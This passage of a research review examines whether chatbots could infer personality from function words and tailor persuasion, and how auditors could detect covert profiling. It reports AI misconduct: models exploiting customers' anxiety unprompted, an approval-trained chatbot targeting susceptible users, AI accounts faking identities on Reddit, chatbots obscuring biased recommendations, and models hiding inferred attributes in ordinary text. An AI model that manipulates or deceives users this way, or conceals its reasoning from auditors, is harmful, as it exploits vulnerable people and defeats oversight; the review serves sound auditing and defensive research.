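Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. It is less clear whether it would emerge with real users. The simulated ratings were consistent and came after every reply, whereas real users rate few replies and for many different reasons.

### The missing link to function words

No study appears to test whether models infer a trait from function words and then, without being asked, use it to persuade people effectively. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closest because its models used customers' anxiety to sell to them without being instructed to tailor their replies. However, the anxiety was stated explicitly, so the models did not have to infer it, and the experiment did not measure how the replies affected people.

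If the anxiety were visible only in function words, a rough calculation suggests that the effect would fall from 6.7 percentage points of extra exploitation to about half a point. At a correlation of .11, a chatbot would correctly sort customers into anxious and calm about 53.5% of the time, leaving 2 × 0.535 − 1, or 7%, of the original difference. If around 10% of replies were exploitative, researchers would need roughly 60,000 independent replies from each group to detect such a gap reliably. That is feasible, since Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies in total.

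## Whether tailoring to inferred traits persuades people more

Language models can be very persuasive without any information about the person they are talking to, and giving them personal information usually adds little. In the largest set of experiments, it increased the shift in people's opinions by less than half a percentage point. Participants in those experiments had supplied the information themselves. Traits inferred from someone's writing will often be wrong, so tailoring to them should add even less.

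### How persuasive models are without a profile

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a position on British policy. AI raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after training against the AI.

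The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

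Knowledge of the listener probably explains little of the AI's lead over human persuaders. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But the researchers didn't test whether a profile of the listener would have made the AI even more persuasive.

### Ads matched to measured personality

Some of the best evidence for tailoring comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In one test, 471 people compared an iPhone ad that GPT-3 had written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" with one for someone "reserved and quiet", then filled in a Big Five questionnaire. Preference shifted towards the extravert's ad by 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in extraversion. The corresponding shifts were 0.20 for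 conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. Across all the paper's tests, with 1,788 people in total, 20 of 33 matching effects were statistically significant.

Most of these tests compared an ad tailored to the reader with ads tailored to other kinds of people. An introvert may prefer the ad for introverts only because the ad for extraverts is off-putting, in which case an untailored ad would have worked as well.

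For the last study, which included ordinary ads, Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote ads tailored to the trait on which each person was furthest from average. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. Comparing each person's answers to both ads gave a difference of $58. For Nike sneakers, the differences were $5 and $2, and neither was significant.

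The $117 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from a few dollars to over $200, and nobody actually bought a trip. Matching affected people's ratings of the ads more reliably than it affected the amounts they said they would pay.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a similar pattern in political ads. A language model scored ten real Facebook ads for their appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated an ad more persuasive when its score was closer to their own openness, as measured by a questionnaire. This result, too, is based on ratings of the ads rather than changes in opinion.

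*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring to openness and neuroticism with 400 people. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line ads for a phone, and each participant rated one ad from 1 to 5 before taking a personality test. The table shows the ratings of the AI-written ads.

| Ad written for | Question | People high on the trait | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Liking the product | 4.14 | 3.71 |
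| Openness | Intention to buy | 4.14 | 3.69 |
| Openness | Interest in finding out more | 4.33 | 3.73 |
| Neuroticism | Liking the product | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| Neuroticism | Intention to buy | 3.77 | 4.15 |
| Neuroticism | Interest in finding out more | 3.97 | 4.29 |

All three differences for openness are significant, and none of those for neuroticism are. Even the openness result may not be due to tailoring, because it comes from comparing different people's reactions to the same ad, and open people might be keener on any ad for a new phone.

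The neuroticism result weakens the case for tailoring persuasion to traits inferred from function words, because neuroticism is the trait that function words reveal best. Matz and colleagues left it out of their ads because they expected a message written for emotionally stable people to appeal to everyone. Extraversion had the strongest matching effects but is nearly undetectable from function words. Openness is the most promising of the five traits because it has some matching effect and a weak link to the use of articles.

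An anxious person might still respond to reassurance, which is hard to offer in a one-line phone ad. Many of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested generated promises of relief for anxious customers, but nobody measured whether the promises worked.

### Debates and political messages

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailoring to demographic data instead of personality. In 600 short online debates, participants argued with another person or with GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts the participant had reported: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

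The best-known figure from this experiment is that GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of moving people towards its side. This is easy to misread as the effect of the data, but the comparison is with a human opponent who had no data. GPT-4 without data already had 21.9% higher odds than that human, although this difference could be chance. Dividing one by the other gives

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

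so the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. In other words, the informed version would be the more persuasive of the two in about 60% of comparisons, leaving out ties. The difference between the two versions was only just significant (p = .04), with about 150 debates for each.

GPT-4's writing style, as measured by LIWC, hardly differed between the two versions, so the model presumably tailored its choice of arguments more than its wording. The same six facts did not detectably help human debaters.

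Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for tailoring in a much larger experiment. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten demographic and political attributes, and GPT-4 wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four issues. Arguments based on a person's true attributes raised support by 4.83 points, and arguments based on false attributes raised it by 3.12. Arguments written without any personal information raised it most, by 6.20 points, but the difference between these and the accurately targeted arguments was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 nine attributes instead of one made no clear difference.

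Teeny and Matz objected that simple demographics were a poor test of personalisation, and that rich psychological characteristics would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their own result doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring. But they point out that demographics strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get demographic data but not psychological data. The point about access applies less to chatbots, since a company with years of someone's chats could try to infer their psychology.

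*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In three experiments, researchers used language models to try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in the UK on political issues. Some models were given the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and some were also given, or had been trained on, demographic and political data. On average, this personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the change in opinion. No personalisation method added more than one point.

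Other changes to the models increased persuasion more than personal data did. An instruction to persuade with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so using personal data had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. Two psychological strategies, including one that appeals to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

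The 0.43 points are the effect of giving the model the information before the conversation starts. A model without it can still respond to what the person says. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, and adapting during the conversation may explain some of that difference.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The result from Salvi and colleagues is therefore the exception among the political experiments. It may be partly due to chance, but the format could also matter. They limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, and choosing the right argument may help more when there is so little room for facts.

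The table summarizes these results. In every experiment, the information about people came from their own answers, so none tested a profile that a model had inferred.

| Experiment | Information about the person | Compared with | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One Big Five trait | Generic ad | Rome: +$117; sneakers: not significant |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness or neuroticism | Other people seeing the same ad | Openness: +0.43 to +0.60 on a 5-point scale; neuroticism: not significant |
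| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without them | About 49% higher odds |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic or political facts | Message without them | −1.37 points, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Initial opinion and reasons, demographics | Models without them | +0.43 points |

Most of these tests used models that are several generations old. Current models may tailor messages better, but they may also write better generic ones, so the gap between the two won't necessarily grow.

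### Adapting to hidden physiological signals

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that made its own inferences about people as they talked. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken arguments with GPT-4 Turbo, which opposed an opinion they held. In two of the four, GPT-4 Turbo received the headset's data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer their state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. The participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

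When people didn't know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. After they were told about it, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance.

But over the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a 7-point scale when it had the signals, and this effect didn't clearly shrink after disclosure. They moved at least one point in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% without. Someone who knows about the sensing may therefore find the chatbot less convincing and still be influenced by it. This is tentative because the study had only 24 people, and disclosure always came halfway through, so people may have been getting tired of arguing.

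Two studies that measured personality also suggest that telling people about the tailoring doesn't remove its advantage. Matz and colleagues found that telling people an AI had written the ads for particular personalities did not significantly change the effects of matching. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that political ads tailored to personality kept their advantage even with pop-up warnings.

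It is unclear whether the heart-rate and pupil data helped GPT-4 Turbo. The version that received these signals also had extra instructions, and it argued more assertively. About 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% for the other version. Researchers could test whether accurate signals matter by giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate. In Ψ-Bench, the simulation described in the previous section, using a very different person's profile still produced a good part of the gain.

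In a pilot test by Wei and colleagues, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation 99.6% of the time when the model had both signals such as heart rate and an instruction to use them, but only 3% of the time when it had the signals alone. Raw heart rate numbers are much harder to act on than a sentence such as "I feel very anxious", which many models exploited without being told to. Statistics about someone's pronouns would probably also be hard to act on.

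### The undisclosed Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested replies tailored to inferred attributes on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Anonymous AI-run accounts argued with people who had posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. For some of the replies, a language model first inferred the person's attributes, such as age, gender and political orientation, from their earlier posts. The experiment became public in 2025, and the researchers abandoned it after a backlash.

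Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that the accounts used GPT-4o and reached the 98th percentile of the forum's real users at changing people's minds. In a test by OpenAI, contractors had rated GPT-4o's arguments, written in the forum's style, at only about the 78th percentile.

The AI accounts also falsely claimed to be, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Personal stories like these can persuade readers whatever their traits. The 98th percentile ranks the AI against human users, so it doesn't measure how much the inferred attributes contributed. Those attributes were also mainly demographic facts, which a model could infer from what people wrote about their lives, without using function words.

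Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie. That seems right. A weakness of the laboratory evidence is that ethics rules keep most researchers from testing the methods a dishonest persuader would use.

### What an inferred profile is worth

The laboratory results can be combined with the accuracy of trait inference to estimate how much a profile is worth. If a matching message gains m compared with a generic one and a mismatched message loses m, the normal model from earlier sections gives, for a correlation of r between the inferred trait and the real one,

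expected gain = (2/π) × arcsin(r) × m.

This formula may underestimate the benefit of tailoring, because it assumes that a mismatch reduces persuasion equally for everyone. A system makes most of its mistakes about people near the average, and an ad for extraverts may work almost as well on someone who is only slightly introverted. If the effect of matching instead grows in proportion to a person's distance from the average, the system keeps a share r of the benefit of perfect knowledge.

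The table applies both versions to two of the results above. Function words alone give a correlation of roughly .10, Facebook posts typically give .29, and GPT-4 achieved .44 by steering the conversation towards personality.

| r | Benefit kept, equal effects | Benefit kept, proportional effects | Rome trip ($117 with the measured trait) | Political opinion (0.43 points with self-reported data) |
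|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 6% | 10% | $7 to $12 | 0.03 to 0.04 points |
| .29 | 19% | 29% | $22 to $34 | 0.08 to 0.12 points |
| .44 | 29% | 44% | $34 to $51 | 0.12 to 0.19 points |

The dollar figures are somewhat generous because Rome was the more successful of the two products and the ads targeted each person's most extreme trait. The 0.43-point figure came from opinions and demographics, so applying that figure to personality is a guess.

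A more direct estimate is possible for one function-word cue, the use of articles, which correlates with openness at .09 in the pooled research. Openness shifted people's preference between two iPhone ads by 0.16 standard deviations. If articles are related to ad preference only through openness, someone who uses them one standard deviation more than average would lean towards the "open" ad by 0.09 × 0.16, or about 0.014 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 40,000 people to detect a correlation that small reliably.

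Tailoring to a wrongly inferred trait could also reduce persuasion more than tailoring to a correct one increases it. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages based on false attributes were about half as persuasive as generic ones, and those based on accurate attributes were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar result from two studies of donation appeals. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, but correctly personalised appeals did better in only one.

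If a mismatched message loses twice as much persuasion as a matched one gains, a system has to be right two thirds of the time to break even. In the normal model that requires a correlation of .50, which is more than GPT-4 achieved on average even when it led the conversation. Below that level, sending everyone the generic message would work better.

The system could reduce mismatches by tailoring only to people with extreme scores. At r = .29, it correctly classifies 73% of people whose text scores are two standard deviations from average, which raises the expected gain from 19% to 46% of m. But only about one person in 20 scores that far from average in either direction.

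### Whether small gains add up

These small numbers could still matter because a chatbot can talk to millions of people. Suppose 10% of customers accept a generic offer and 11% accept one that matches their true personality. If the effects are equal for everyone, tailoring at r = .10 would add about 600 sales per million customers, and tailoring at r = .29 would add about 1,900. Writing a separate message for each customer costs almost nothing, so a company might well find this worthwhile.

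But scale also makes improvements to the generic message more valuable. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to use facts and evidence increased persuasion more than five times as much as personal data did, and it needed no profile. A company could do both, but tailoring has drawbacks that better arguments don't. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people were 3 percentage points more likely to identify a tailored message as written by AI. A company caught secretly profiling its users could also lose far more than 1,900 sales.

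Repeated contact is a stronger argument. The effect of one conversation fades, but a chatbot can have another before it is gone. If each conversation adds d to a person's opinion and a share s of the effect survives until the next one, the total eventually reaches

d + ds + ds² + … = d / (1 − s).

In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. With monthly conversations, the total effect would therefore level off at about 1.7 times that of one conversation. If the effect fades by the same proportion each week, about 81% remains after a week, and the total from weekly conversations would level off at about five times the effect of one. The 0.08 points that tailoring adds at r = .29 would then grow to about 0.4, roughly what accurate personal data adds in a single conversation.

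This probably overstates the build-up, since a persuader runs out of new arguments and people get tired of hearing them. It also assumes that tailoring keeps helping. Someone the system has misjudged would get the wrong kind of message every week, and the damage would also accumulate. A chatbot could correct the profile by watching which arguments work on someone, but it would then be learning from their reactions rather than from their function words.

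There is little direct evidence on repeated tailoring. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people rated AI-written messages encouraging them to exercise. Tailoring to personality made no difference to the ratings of individual messages, but people's overall impressions varied with how many tailored messages they had seen. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), personalisation can lead people to see an AI more as a friend than a tool. People may be more open to advice from a friend, so the relationship could eventually matter more than the wording of any one message.

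### Persuasion outside experiments

Linch argues that AI is probably less persuasive in the real world than in experiments. If models were better persuaders than professionals, we would expect to have seen larger effects by now. Linch's best guess is that models are somewhere between an average person and an average professional in their general ability to influence people.

Hackenburg and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their 2026 results. Their participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in a political conversation, and few people would give a campaign that much attention. At a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI also increased charity donations over a neutral chat by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but participants were donating from a £1 bonus. About four and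 a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation.

Ordinary chatbots avoid some of these obstacles. Their users start the conversations and come back regularly, so an operator that wanted to persuade them would not have to compete for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public.

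The lack of real-world evidence is only weakly reassuring. Matz and colleagues point out that when every message is written for one person, outsiders find it almost impossible to reconstruct what someone saw. An operator could measure the effect by comparing tailored and generic replies across its own users, but would have little reason to publish the result.

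## How covert profiling can be detected and blocked

Accusing a system of covert profiling means claiming that it inferred a user's trait, that the trait changed its replies, and that someone intended this. No single method can prove all three claims, and the methods available to an investigator depend mostly on what they can observe.

| What the investigator can see | Method | What it can prove |
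|---|---|---|
| Only the replies | Matched-pair audit | Use of a cue, though not necessarily of a trait |
| A user's exported records | Comparing saved memories with the user's messages | Inference, if the system wrote it down |
| The model's activations | Probe | That a trait is readable, which falls short of use |
| The model's activations | Altering what the model represents about the user | Use of a trait |
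| Instructions, logs and reasoning text | Reading them | Intent, if somebody put it in writing |

### Testing a chatbot from outside

Independent auditors can usually only send a chatbot messages and read the replies. The best test available to them is a matched-pair audit, in which they send two inputs that differ in one cue and compare the results. Suppose an auditor suspects that a gym's chatbot puts more pressure on people who use many first-person pronouns and negations. One pair of messages might look like this:

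| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Many pronouns and negations | I don't know if I should keep my membership. I haven't been since May, and I'm not sure the price is fair. |
| Few | Should the membership continue? The last visit was in May, and it's unclear whether the price is fair. |

The audit then has four steps:

1. Write hundreds of such pairs about different requests.
2. Send each version several times, always in a new conversation, because a chatbot's replies vary by chance.
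3. Shuffle the replies and have people or a language model score them for pressure ("decide today"), emotional appeals ("you deserve peace of mind") and product claims, without knowing which version produced which reply.
4. Average the scores for each version and subtract one average from the other within each pair.

Before scoring, the auditor should remove phrases the chatbot copied from the user. ChatGPT mirrors its users' negations and pronouns, so the scorers would be able to identify the version from a copied "I don't know."

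The number of pairs depends on the standardised paired difference d, which is the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

pairs, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.1 this gives 28², or 784 pairs. Testing pressure, emotional appeals and product claims separately creates three chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% between them raises the number to about 1,050.

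Sending each message more times reduces the number of pairs the audit needs but increases the number of replies. Suppose 80% of the variance in the differences comes from randomness in the replies and the rest from real variation between requests. The audit then needs 784 pairs and 1,568 replies with one reply per version, or about 220 pairs and 4,400 replies with ten. The extra replies may still be worthwhile, since they are easier to collect than good pairs are to write.

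However, 784 pairs could be far too few to detect targeting based on function words. If a tenth of all replies contain pressure and the two replies in a pair vary independently, d = 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap estimated earlier for anxiety that shows only in function words was about half a point, and detecting it would take roughly 60,000 pairs. If an audit with 784 pairs finds nothing, that is decent evidence against blatant targeting but almost none against an effect of half a point.

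### When changing a pronoun changes the request

The main confound is that function words carry meaning. Deleting the negation from "I don't want to cancel" reverses the request. The auditor can avoid this only by replacing negations with content words, as "unclear" replaces "I'm not sure" above, but then the two versions differ in more than function words. The first gym message also presents the doubts as the customer's own, while the second doesn't say whose they are. A chatbot that reassures only the first customer may therefore be responding to what that customer wrote rather than profiling them.

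In the closest precedent, an experiment on vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by replacing each statement of vulnerability with one of 12 rewordings. They did the same for its control, so that the result would not depend on a single sentence. An audit of function words could do this too, and discard any pair that independent readers judge to differ in meaning.

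The audit would also need two comparisons. In one, the auditor changes just as many words but keeps the rates of pronouns and negations the same. If the replies shift as much as before, the chatbot is sensitive to wording in general. In the other, the customer says outright that they feel anxious. Many models exploited such statements, so an audit that can't detect a reaction to them is unlikely to detect a reaction to pronouns.

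A difference that remains after these checks shows that the chatbot responds to the cue. It doesn't show that the chatbot inferred that the writer was anxious, because a model could respond to an informal style directly. It also doesn't show intent. Jiang and colleagues could compare replies with and without a sales goal because they wrote the hidden instructions themselves, but an outsider can't remove a real company's goal to make the same comparison.

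### Real accounts, simulated users and self-reports from chatbots

Auditors would like to send their thousands of messages through the programming interface (API) that companies offer developers, but the replies may differ from what ordinary users see. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which identical prompts got different replies through direct model calls than in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots personalise their replies. An audit without user history could therefore miss tailoring that long-standing users receive.

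Recruiting real users would solve this, but it is difficult on a large scale. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes simulating users with language-model agents instead. This is promising for testing how a system reacts to what people talk about, but doubtful for testing how it reacts to function words, because the agents write like language models. An auditor would have to check that the agents' rates of pronouns and negations vary as much as real people's do.

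Simple counts can reveal changes that nobody thought to score. In the headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, the chatbot with hidden signals asked fewer questions and its conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average, although the length of its replies did not change reliably. Both versions asked some questions and made some plain statements, so nobody could have identified the version from one reply.

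Asking the chatbot what it has inferred is much less reliable. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which a chatbot recommended different universities and neighbourhoods depending on the user's identity, and gave explanations that obscured the difference. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), researchers gave models three facts about a user, had them write a personalised response, and asked them to label each claim about the user as grounded, reasonably inferred, stereotyped or fabricated. The study warns that such self-monitoring is misleading. Labelling claims would also miss a reply that put more pressure on an anxious user without making any claim about them.

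### What exported records reveal and miss

A user's data export can include the notes that the system wrote about that person, which an outsider never sees. Dash and colleagues could trace each ChatGPT memory to the message that triggered it. If an export contained the note "User is prone to anxiety" and the user had never written anything like that, it would be good evidence that the system had inferred the trait. An investigator would first have to rule out other sources, such as an uploaded file.

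Exports omit any inference that the system did not write down, including a profile that exists only in the model's activations during a chat. The on-screen memory summary is also incomplete, and users may not notice when the system saves a new memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* describes first-hand use of ChatGPT in which the "memory updated" notification did not appear every time it saved one.

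A saved memory also doesn't prove that the chatbot used it. ChatGPT users can test this by sending the same request many times in temporary chats with and without personalisation, then comparing the replies. This amounts to a matched-pair audit with the stored information as the cue. A consistent difference would show that the stored information or custom instructions affect the replies, but not which item was responsible.

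### Looking inside the model and the company

Engineers at the company, and any auditors it lets in, can examine the model directly. Since a probe can't tell them whether the model uses a trait, they can remove the information and see whether the behaviour stops. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* applies this idea to implicit cues to race, gender and age. It examines whether a larger internal response to the cues goes with a larger change in the reply, and whether removing the direction of that response suppresses the change. If d is a direction of length 1 in the activations h, the simplest way to remove it is

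h′ = h − (d·h)d.

The product d·h measures how far the activations point along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that much, leaving the rest unchanged.

The same method could help explain why the pronoun-heavy version draws extra pressure, which the matched-pair audit leaves open. Researchers could take the direction that separates "I feel very anxious" from "I feel calm" and remove it while the model answers the gym messages. If the extra pressure disappeared, the model had probably been treating the pronouns and negations as a sign of anxiety. Researchers could also remove a random direction as a control. If that removed the pressure too, the procedure may just be damaging the model. If the pressure remained after the anxiety direction was removed, the result would be harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues could reliably change a model's behaviour only by working with all its layers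 at once, so removing a direction from one layer might miss most of the representation.

The best evidence of intent is what the people behind a system wrote, such as hidden instructions, plans for experiments on users, and training goals. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), researchers built a companion chatbot that adapted to people's function words without telling them. Before each reply, a program analyzed the user's last five messages using LIWC's function-word categories and turned the result into a written instruction, for example to be casual and friendly. The system matched the user's style and did not infer personality traits. Participants could not see the instruction, but anyone with access to logs of the full prompts could have read it.

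Logs that contain no instruction to target users are much weaker evidence. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval learned to target susceptible users without being told to, so a reviewer would have found manipulation but no evidence of intent. A model's reasoning text may reveal a plan to exploit someone, but it can also present harmful advice as helpful, as that chatbot's did.

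### Private attributes in assistants' messages

A stored profile can also leak to other people. Huang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *InferPriv* (October 2026), using assistants that write messages on a user's behalf. Each assistant received 27 ordinary facts about a fictional person and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, Muslim faith or financial distress. It then answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. Another model read only the answer and made up to three guesses about the person's private attributes.

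The benchmark has 950 cases, each with five replies. The researchers counted a case as a leak if any of the five replies revealed the attribute. They counted leaks only in tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also ran every task without those records and subtracted the correct guesses that still occurred. The table shows the results with an ordinary instruction and with an instruction not to overshare.

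| Model | Named the attribute, ordinary | Guessable, ordinary | Named the attribute, privacy instruction | Guessable, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

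With the privacy instruction, most of the models almost never named the attribute but still gave it away through details. An assistant might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, and the recipient could then guess diabetes. Deleting the condition names from the records hardly helped. GPT-6.1-Sol's leak rate, measured by the guessing model's top guess, was 21.0% with the names and 20.6% without them. More reasoning before the reply greatly reduced direct mentions under the ordinary instruction, but not the indirect clues.

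Counting the worst of five replies overstates how often the problem would occur in a single reply. GPT-6.1-Sol's 25.2% corresponds to a rate of about 6% to 25% per reply, depending on how unevenly the leaks were spread. The people were fictional, and the assistants received the evidence as written records, so InferPriv doesn't show that models infer anything from function words.

An auditor could improve a matched-pair audit by having a second model guess from each reply whether the user was anxious, as well as scoring the replies for pressure or emotional appeals. Guesses that beat chance would suggest tailoring that the scorers had not thought to look for. But this test can fail. Galada, Shastri and Ray Choudhury (2026) found in *Synthesis Smuggling* that models can hide attributes they have inferred about a user in text that looks ordinary.

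### Rewriting messages before sending them

Users can try to hide their style by having another language model rewrite what they type. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about a writer's traits this removes. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from original texts, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini polish or rephrase the texts, and ran the same classifiers on the new versions.

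Rewriting lowered the classifiers' average F1 score for personality from .658 to .602. F1 is an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scored .514, so rewriting removed about 39% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing.

This may overstate the protection from rewriting, because a profiler who expected rewritten messages could train a classifier on rewritten text to detect the cues that remain. On the other hand, the prompts asked only for clearer or smoother writing, and a rewriter told to disguise the writer might remove more cues.

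Rewriting seems to protect least where function words are most informative. The link between pronouns and neuroticism remained statistically significant after rewriting, as did the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism, whose correlation was .190 before and .199 after. Sourati and colleagues list the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that rewriting weakened, but its correlation only fell from .064 to .055. That drop made the link non-significant, but it could easily be due to chance.

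Rewriting the texts also skewed the classifiers toward labeling their writers as open, agreeable and introverted. A user might therefore still receive messages tailored to the wrong personality.

Dash and colleagues tried more drastic rewriting that removes the connection between the user and a sensitive topic. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the reformulated queries prevented attribution to the user while preserving the request. But the average similarity in meaning to the original was at most .59, where 1 means identical, so some of the requests may have lost useful detail. They used open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. People with a powerful enough computer can run these models themselves, which avoids showing the original message to an outside rewriting service.

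Rewriting may remove signs of distress that a chatbot should respond to. The rewritten cannabis question no longer shows that the person is struggling, so it is more likely to get a list of tips than any support. Disclosing symptoms also makes models more likely to recommend professional help, so a rewriter that deletes the disclosure could make that recommendation less likely.

Evening out how often someone uses "I" should do less harm, since that frequency is a poor marker of distress. But a rewriter can't treat every function word as a matter of style that is safe to change, because "I can't do this any more" could be the most important sentence in the conversation.

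### Limiting what the system remembers

Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from using details of one chat to personalise the next. It doesn't delete past chats, so OpenAI still holds text it could use to build a profile. The model can also still infer traits within a single conversation from what the user has typed so far.

ChatGPT can be considerably less useful without memory. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what equipment they need to control the flash on their underwater camera. Using saved details of the user's camera, housing and flashes, ChatGPT recommends a specific part, whereas without memory it gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. A company's demonstration will show the feature at its best, but having to explain the same equipment in every chat is a nuisance.

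A narrower limit could keep most of this benefit. The system could store short factual notes, such as the camera model, without keeping old messages available for later replies. This would give the chatbot little to base a style profile on. The system could also avoid storing psychological conclusions, or delete them after a few weeks.

Making saved notes expire would keep a bad week from becoming a lasting note about anxiety. But someone with a long illness may not want to explain it again in every conversation, so users should probably be able to choose which notes to keep. Turning memory off doesn't stop every use of personal context. OpenAI says it still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which preserves some protection for people in danger.

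### Showing users what the system inferred

Users can't correct or object to an inference they never see, and unless law or policy requires disclosure, they depend on the company to show it to them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when they see such inferences. The researchers built a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history, draws further conclusions from them, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves, some chosen by the users and others chosen by the tool as especially sensitive.

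Most people were curious rather than upset. They gave the inferences an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5 and considered 77% of them accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. People were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive but unsurprising ones.

A personality profile based on function words would probably surprise almost everyone, since few people know that their use of "I" or "the" could reveal anything. It would also be hard to check. If the system inferred someone's job, it could show them the message in which they mentioned a meeting, but no single message shows that a person says "I" unusually often. The system would have to show the person their rate, how it compares with other people's, and how weakly it relates to the trait.

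Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 when the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it to show ads, and 2.3 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. One participant found visible, ad-style recommendations less intrusive "if you're not changing how it talks to you". This is only one opinion, but it suggests that some people would object more to covert tailoring than to ordinary advertising.

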